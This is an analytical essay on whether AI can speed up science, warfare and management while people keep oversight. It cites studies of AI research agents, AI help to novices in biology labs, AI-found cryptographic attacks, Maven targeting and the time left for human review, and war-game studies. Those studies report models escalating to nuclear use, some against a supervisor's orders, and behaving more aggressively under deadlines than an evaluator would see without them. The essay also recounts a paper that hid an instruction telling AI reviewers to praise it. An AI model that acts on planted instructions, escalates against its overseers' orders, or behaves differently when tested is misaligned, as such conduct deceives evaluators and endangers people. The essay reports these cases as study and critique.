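AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It does nothing else and takes no actions. In 2020, the organisers of a blind competition tested it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, so nobody could have trained it on the answers. AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, which helps biologists decide what to measure. A biologist who relies on a wrong prediction may lose months, but she can find the error with an experiment.

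Such a system brings large gains with little risk of losing control, because people choose the questions and carry out the tests. General AI can suggest hypotheses across all of biology, so its claims are more varied and harder to score in advance. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a Copenhagen group had already studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

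The dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects how much evidence there is. If a model reaches a research group's conclusion after seeing the group's findings, the agreement is not independent confirmation. Another laboratory can test whether the enzymes work as claimed, but finding out what Claude contributed would require a record of everything the researchers had told it.

A single experiment is also less convincing when an AI produces many hypotheses and most of them are wrong. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 enzymes and 20 of them work. A test that detects 90 per cent of the working enzymes but also passes 5 per cent of the others will pass 18 that work and 49 that don't. If the laboratory repeats the test on those 67, and the errors are independent, about 16 real discoveries and 2 or 3 false ones remain. The extra 67 tests delay publication, but they raise the share of real discoveries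 from 27 to 87 per cent.

### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research includes deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) tested agents on such research by giving them the central questions of two good but still unpublished papers on AI. Those papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

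The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. With almost no human help, they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was their judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. After a few signals failed, the other concluded that no useful signal existed, which one grader called a "huge leap". Both agents spent less than half their budget for the model.

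The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. In fifteen rounds of self-review, the AI reviewer never accepted a paper. The agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they can't confirm this, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

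They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. This is good news for control, but honest work that answers the wrong question still wastes its readers' time. In this study, the people who found the flaws had spent months on the same questions, and few laboratories can assign such an expert to every AI-written paper.

The study has serious limits. It covers only two papers. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but developers have since released more capable models. Ordinary peer review would not necessarily have given a better verdict. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and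 about half of the accepted papers would have failed in a second round.

AI is also straining peer review. Retraction Watch describes a paper with a hidden instruction telling AI reviewers to give it a good review, written inside a graph in tiny letters of the same colour. The publisher retracted the paper. An audit found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Software can easily catch made-up references, but it can't yet reliably judge whether an experiment was worth doing.

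### Correct results that help attackers

More checking makes most research safer, but confirming a result that could help someone build a weapon or break encryption makes that result more dangerous.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the developers' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

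| | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant (P = 0.759 for the sequence and 0.059 for the cells). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect or doubling it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

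So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The pooled estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, which would mean about 7 people finishing in the AI group for the 5 who did in the internet group. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19 and 40 per cent. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because the models date from mid-2025 and the participants were novices. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

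Breaking codes requires no hands-on skill because it takes place entirely on computers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that experts had examined for more than two years. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, but the case suggests that money can replace some of the expertise an attacker would otherwise need.

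On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based encryption, which hides information in mathematical grids with many dimensions. Cryptographers value it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers. Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* reproduces the company's statement that unreleased Claude models found a theoretically faster attack on some of the problems behind two new encryption standards. The attack is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

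Suppose, for example, that an old method takes *n*³ steps for a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 1,000,000*n*². The new method is faster once *n* exceeds a million, but at *n* = 1,000 it is a thousand times slower. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the reviewers interviewed called Anthropic's attack completely impractical. It would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, or about 10³⁰¹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

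The finding is still useful for defense. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind both standards and more in unstructured ones. It recommends combining different kinds of encryption and building systems that can switch quickly to another if one fails. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography should be encouraged, because only such tests can justify trust in it.

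Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. This let outsiders check the work while limiting who knew about the attack. A practical attack would be much harder to handle, because reviewers would need the details to confirm it, and any of them could leak or use it. Engineers would also need time to replace the broken encryption. This delay is worse in biology, because nobody can update people's immune systems as quickly as software.

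### AI that improves AI

When AI helps with AI research, it helps produce a more capable AI that can assist with the next round. This feedback loop could speed up every other science, but it could also leave people less and less time to check each new system before it starts work on its successor.

Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each generation makes researchers 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how many months each generation takes.

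| Work needed for each new generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Twice as much | 12 | 16 | 21.3 | 28.4 |

In the first row, progress accelerates sharply, and if the pattern continued forever, all future generations would arrive within 36 months. In practice, shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results would break the pattern. Suppose people need three months to check each generation and AI can't shorten this. The check takes up a fifth of the first cycle but almost half of the fourth, so a developer gains more and more by skipping it.

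In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude was leading. If Claude's 26 per cent took up no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Supervision reduces this gain, though Claude may also speed up work that people lead.

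OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too was OpenAI's own assessment. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. In July, OpenAI had also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models doesn't mention this contribution.

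Outside measurements show less sign of acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), sees no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

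These findings are compatible with the developers' claims. AI may be doing much more of the work while the work gets harder at the same rate, as in the table's second row. The index may also miss gains that matter inside a laboratory. On present evidence, the loop has started, but nobody outside the companies has shown that it is speeding up progress.

A crucial unknown is how much AI research requires the judgement that the agents in the two case studies lacked. Agents already beat experts at some tasks with a clear score, such as making a small model train faster. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress comes from such tasks and how much from open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from tasks with a clear score, agents could accelerate development long before they can write a good paper.

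A clear score also makes checking seem easier than it is. A test can confirm that a new model writes better code, but not that it will behave well in situations the test leaves out. If an AI writes both the training program and the safety tests for its successor, its blind spots can affect both. People would then need to check the tests too, which is one reason some propose a waiting period before a model helps build the next one.

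### Where checking can keep up

Mathematics offers the safest large gain. If developers formalise proofs before publishing them and mathematicians read the formal statements, AI can produce theorems about as fast as people can find uses for them. People will take longer to understand the theorems, but if the proofs are correct, this only causes delay.

In experimental science, laboratories can keep control by letting AI make more proposals than they test and treating the untested ones as guesses. They don't need an autonomous agent for this, because a system like Bengio's Scientist AI, which only estimates how likely an explanation is, could make many of the proposals. The speed of discovery would then depend on how much laboratories can test, so new equipment and trained staff might help more than a more intelligent model. In open-ended research, agents can already take over much of the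 engineering if experts choose the questions and decide when to abandon an approach.

Dangerous knowledge can be checked only by a limited group, so some errors that a wider public would have caught will be missed. AI research is the hardest case, because its output doesn't stay in the laboratory and may weaken the methods people use to check it. The three features suggested that control would be easy in science, but this is therefore true of a Lean proof and not of an AI that designs its own successor.

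## Can armies use AI's speed and keep command?

Commanders often can't put off acting on an AI's proposal the way a laboratory can, because the enemy may fire or move away in the meantime. The enemy also tries to deceive any system that looks for targets, and a missile strike can't be undone. These conditions make AI harder to control in war than in science, management or economics, but armies already use it there on a large scale.

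### What Maven does

The US military's main AI targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), it combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another component proposes a weapon for each target. The platform also runs language models. Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026) cites people familiar with the operations as saying that these included Claude during the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

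Much of what Maven does is ordinary staff work. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day and has replaced the Marines' manual situation reports. The Pentagon has extended it to logistics, budgets and force readiness (*Cameron Stanley*, ExecutiveGov, 2026). If the system miscounts spare parts, an officer can usually correct the number later.

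AI can also steer drones. When jamming cuts the radio link to a remotely controlled drone, the pilot loses control, but software on board can keep flying it. The army may let the software fly only the last few seconds towards a target that a person has picked, or it may let the software choose the target as well. Outsiders often can't tell which it has done. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

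The most striking figures about Maven are official claims, not results from controlled tests. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the US agency for satellite imagery, has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. That would be a hundredfold saving in staff, but output here means the number of targets produced, not the number that were correct.

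US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total for the first month at 13,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the opening nearly double the scale of the 2003 attack on Iraq. These totals don't separate Maven's contribution from that of the aircraft and missiles, or show how many targets the analysts had identified correctly.

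The pace did not bring victory either. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The number of targets struck is a proxy objective, like the points in Wiener's war game, and it can rise while the war goes badly.

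### Forty-five seconds per target

Cooper has promised that people will always decide what to shoot, and his spokesman says that AI does the first screening so that analysts can concentrate on verification. How much control this gives the analysts depends on how much time they have to verify.

Suppose a system proposes 80 targets an hour and a proper review of each takes five minutes. Each hour's targets would then need 400 minutes of review, which is enough work for seven reviewers. A single reviewer would have 45 seconds per target. The table repeats the calculation for the average rate of strikes on the first day in Iran and for the rate that Whitworth claims for Maven.

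| Targets per hour | Reviewers needed at five minutes each | Time per target with one reviewer | Time per target with seven reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (first day in Iran) | 4 | 86 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 80 (example) | 7 | 45 seconds | 5¼ minutes |
| 1,000 (claimed for Maven) | 84 | 3.6 seconds | 25 seconds |

Four people working around the clock could therefore have spent five minutes on every target struck on the first day, and planners can review many targets before a war starts. So a fast campaign doesn't rule out human review. But five minutes may only be enough to read the file. If a reviewer has to spend two hours obtaining a new satellite image and finding out who uses the building, 1,000 targets require 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts.

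The strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February shows why the deeper check matters. An American missile killed 175 people, most of them schoolgirls and staff. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* cites a *New York Times* report that the preliminary investigation found officers had probably worked out the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target. A reviewer who compared the proposal with the database would have found that they agreed, while a recent image would have shown a blue and pink building with sports fields.

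Investigators had not established whether AI contributed to the mistake. Craig Jones of Newcastle University said nobody could rule out that an AI had identified the school as a military target. The error could also have been entirely human. Either way, the promise that people make the final decision did not protect the school, because they relied on the same faulty record.

Over-reliance on automated advice makes short reviews even weaker. In one experiment, people corrected an AI less often when doing so took extra effort. A targeting officer may likewise let a wrong suggestion stand, because she can approve a target with one click but may have to justify rejecting it. The experiment didn't involve targeting, so the effect in war could be larger or smaller. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised the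 same concern at a hearing in Washington in September.

An example with invented error rates shows how over-reliance could let wrong targets through. Suppose 5 per cent of the 80 hourly proposals are wrong, or four an hour. Reviewers who have five minutes per proposal catch 90 per cent of the errors, while a single reviewer who has 45 seconds catches 30 per cent. Over ten hours, four wrong targets get through in the first case and 28 in the second, although a person has approved every strike in both.

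The hurried reviewer may not notice that she is doing badly, because she would be right 95 per cent of the time even if she approved every target without looking. A more accurate system could make her less alert, because at an error rate of 1 per cent she would see only about one wrong target every 75 minutes. An army could measure the problem by putting known false targets into the queue during exercises and counting how many its reviewers reject.

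Reviewers could also save most of their time for the riskiest cases. With the same 400 minutes, they might give one minute each to 60 clear cases, such as tanks in an open desert, and 17 minutes each to the 20 targets near homes. But sorting targets by the old database might have put the Minab school among the clear cases.

An enemy will try to exploit the sorting as well. If he learns which shapes and signals the software uses to identify a missile launcher, he can build decoys that have them and disguise the real launchers. One successful trick may work against every unit that uses the same software. An accuracy figure from a peacetime test is a poor guide to this risk, because nobody in the test was trying to fool the system in the way a particular enemy will.

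### When waiting costs more than a mistake

The military case for delegation is strongest in defence against fast attacks. Suppose a ship detects ten missiles 30 seconds before they hit. If the crew has to approve each interception, there is time for one attempt per missile; an automatic system has time for two. If each attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other, an average of three missiles get through with approval and 0.9 without it (10 × 0.3²), so more sailors would die if approval were required.

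Commanders can still control such a system before the attack by switching it on only when they expect missiles, restricting it to a small area around the ship, and letting it fire only at objects with the speed and path of a missile. These limits make it less likely, though still possible, that the system will shoot down an airliner by mistake.

Targets on land are harder. Suppose software spots a possible mobile launcher and is right 95 per cent of the time. Destroying a real launcher is worth *V*, and striking the wrong vehicle does harm *C*. An immediate strike is worth 0.95*V* − 0.05*C* on average. Checking first would catch 90 per cent of the errors, but a real launcher would escape 20 per cent of the time, so the average value would be 0.76*V* − 0.005*C*. Checking is better if *C* is more than about four times *V*. For a vehicle that may be full of civilians, many commanders would put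 *C* far above four times *V*, unless the launcher is about to fire at a city.

A building can't escape while staff review it as a target, so the review is worthwhile whenever the harm it prevents exceeds the effort. The need for speed in missile defence therefore doesn't justify the same speed in attacks on fixed sites. A commander may want to strike many sites at once so that the enemy has no time to recover, but staff can usually review those targets in advance.

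Some officers also fear that a rival would gain an advantage by delegating more to AI. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a US Army student thesis, argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would give an asymmetric advantage to anyone able to develop and control it. Control matters as much as development, because if an army couldn't direct such an AI, the advantage would go to the AI.

### Simulated wars

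Several experiments have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In an early one, which Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, models acted for invented countries. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises it, the models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All of them escalated at the start. Peaceful actions remained more common, but most models occasionally took a violent or nuclear one. In a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't reduce the danger.

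In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move was told it was an accident.

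The models played 21 games with 329 turns. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini chose it once. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and nuclear actions led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

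GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every contest against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won three quarters of its contests. An evaluator who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was. Payne thinks training may have given the model a high threshold for escalation instead of a prohibition, though he can't verify this from outside OpenAI.

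The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made a concession would normally have lost territory. The score also left out the aftermath, which real leaders have to live with in their own country. There were only 21 games, no people played the same game for comparison, and the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because the scenarios differed too.

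*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with far more data. Its 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, had real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

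Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, whereas its predecessor had used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games. The change of version may explain part of this difference, but the rest is probably because Sonnet 4.5 was answering single questions, while its predecessor was playing to win against an opponent who also escalated.

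The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an adviser who wants support for a threat and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Consistency alone isn't enough either, because Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

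Details that seem secondary can change what models recommend. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis, in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

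None of these experiments tested a system like Maven, which marks objects and suggests weapons but doesn't choose between concession and nuclear war. They also don't measure how likely AI is to start a war, and developers have since released newer models. There is little evidence that models are more aggressive than people. In one earlier comparison that both papers cite, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but the models' responses changed with the scenario.

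The experiments do show that a language model's restraint in one set-up may not carry over to another. An army that wants a model to advise its staff would have to test the complete system, with its instructions, documents and tools, and repeat each question many times. Jensen and colleagues also warn that advisory tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal, even if a person always makes the final decision.

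### Pledges, directives and the UN talks

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges don't cover the analysis that reaches the decision-maker. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning and can't check the AI's assessment of it has the same difficulty as the officer with 45 seconds. Some strategists see an advantage in less human control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats seemed more credible when an automated system backed them. A threat that nobody can withdraw may deter an enemy better, but leaders couldn't call it off after a false alarm.

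The main American rule for conventional weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but some systems are exempt, including supervised defences against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The flexible wording lets a ship defend itself, but it sets no minimum time for human review, so it doesn't establish whether 45 seconds is appropriate.

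Existing humanitarian law requires armies using autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, but states have not agreed on international rules specific to these weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider adding such rules. They gave a group of government experts two more years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. They did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty.

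The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. According to *The Guardian*, as summarised in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits, and the United States also opposed binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement that keeps a treaty possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others.

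Supporters of a treaty fear that autonomous weapons will spread before anyone limits them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns of unlawful killings and of attacks for which nobody is accountable. An operator who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, which makes it hard to judge beforehand whether the attack will be proportionate.

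Even a binding treaty could miss much of the problem, because it would cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. If a person approves each of Maven's proposals in 3.6 seconds, the treaty would not cover the system, although she has little more control than the operator of an autonomous weapon. A rule about control would also need to specify what the reviewer must be able to check and how quickly the system may send her new targets.

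### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over a contract worth up to $200 million raised the question of whether an AI company may set such limits itself. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported lethal operations within those limits and opposed autonomous weapons as long as the technology was unreliable.

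On 27 February 2026, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that this label had historically applied to foreign adversaries. In late March, *The Washington Post* reported that the military was still using Anthropic's Claude in the bombing of Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

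Two courts have since ruled differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had argued that the company might keep secret access to its models after delivery, but MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin found it had none. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says the decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

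The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic, by its own account, builds restrictions into Claude. This is compatible with Lin's finding, because a company can train a model before delivery to refuse certain tasks and have no access to it afterwards. For commanders, such a refusal is a loss of control, and it could come in the middle of a lawful operation. They can also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. For people who might become targets of surveillance or autonomous weapons, the refusal is a safeguard that the operator can't switch off.

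A supplier's limits apply only to its own product. The Pentagon's AI portal now offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, so the department can seek different terms from them. Anthropic's refusal can keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but only a law or a treaty could keep other companies' models out too.

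## Can firms let AI manage and still correct it?

Managers can usually spend a day on a decision, and they can reverse most mistakes, though with some loss. But they may not learn for months whether a decision was good, and by then the firm may have handed many more decisions to AI. How hard it is to take the work back depends on what the firm has handed over. AI may do tasks that managers assign, take over assigning and checking work, or set the firm's strategy. Software companies already delegate tasks on a large scale and are handing over much of the checking. AI has set strategy mainly in small shops and simulations.

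### Tasks that managers assign

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents converted 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he isn't neutral. But Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests it already runs on millions of devices.

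Up to 64 agents worked at once. Each piece of code had one agent to write it, two to look for faults and another to correct them. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. Sumner tried this procedure on three files before extending it to all 1,448. When the agents began to interfere with each other's work, he changed their instructions. He generally corrected the process instead of repairing code by hand.

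The finished change added about a million lines. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours to get through it. Sumner read only part of it, but he had a test suite that makes more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it could run on both versions, and the old program's behavior defined the correct result. Even so, 19 known faults got past the reviewers and the tests. One affected a line that worked in the developers' test version but disappeared from the finished program.

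Most programming has no older version to check against. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, or proposed changes to its code. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

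AI probably caused only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their co-workers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain fell to 1.46 times. That estimate is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The company set no limit on AI spending, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Other firms may gain less, especially those with old software. In code collections created before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

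*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that AI tools increased coding activity much more than software releases. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. But developers who used AI started only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. LeadDev breaks the results down differently, reporting 741 per cent more lines of code, 65 per cent more pull requests and 20 per cent more releases.

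Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fit it into the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one can barely make up for a shortage of the other.

A standard formula shows how strong this limit is. If AI work *A* and human work *H* both start at 1 and have equal weight, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

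- If AI work rises by 180 per cent and human work stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent.
- If AI work becomes unlimited and human work stays the same, output rises by 26 per cent.
- If AI work rises by 180 per cent and human work by 50 per cent, output rises by 80 per cent.

The equal weights are invented, but a firm in this position would gain far more from extra reviewers than from extra agents.

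Some of the gain also disappears after release. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

### Work that AI assigns and checks

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference by having AI review the code.

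| Share of pull requests that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so people still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. But the share that went through without any human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent, which meant about nine times as many unreviewed pull requests. Late in the study, the company also began to let AI approve some changes by itself.

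This did no obvious harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The evidence doesn't rule out faults that take years to appear, or working code that nobody in the firm understands.

Human review is also limited in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the rate was only about 50 per cent before coding agents came into use, and it then fell below 30 per cent. The gap in review rates between other AI-assisted work and human work was smaller, and it disappeared when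 the study weighted its results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than core members, although a firm would normally want to check their work more closely.

AI has also supervised other AI systems. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, had a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They later gave it an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds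 tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop lost money in other ways.

Cash used the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that the two shared many blind spots. The reviewing agents at Bun also used the same model as the agents they checked, but they were more useful. This is probably because they only had to find faults in a specific change and the tests could catch some of what they missed, whereas Cash had a vague job and no such tests.

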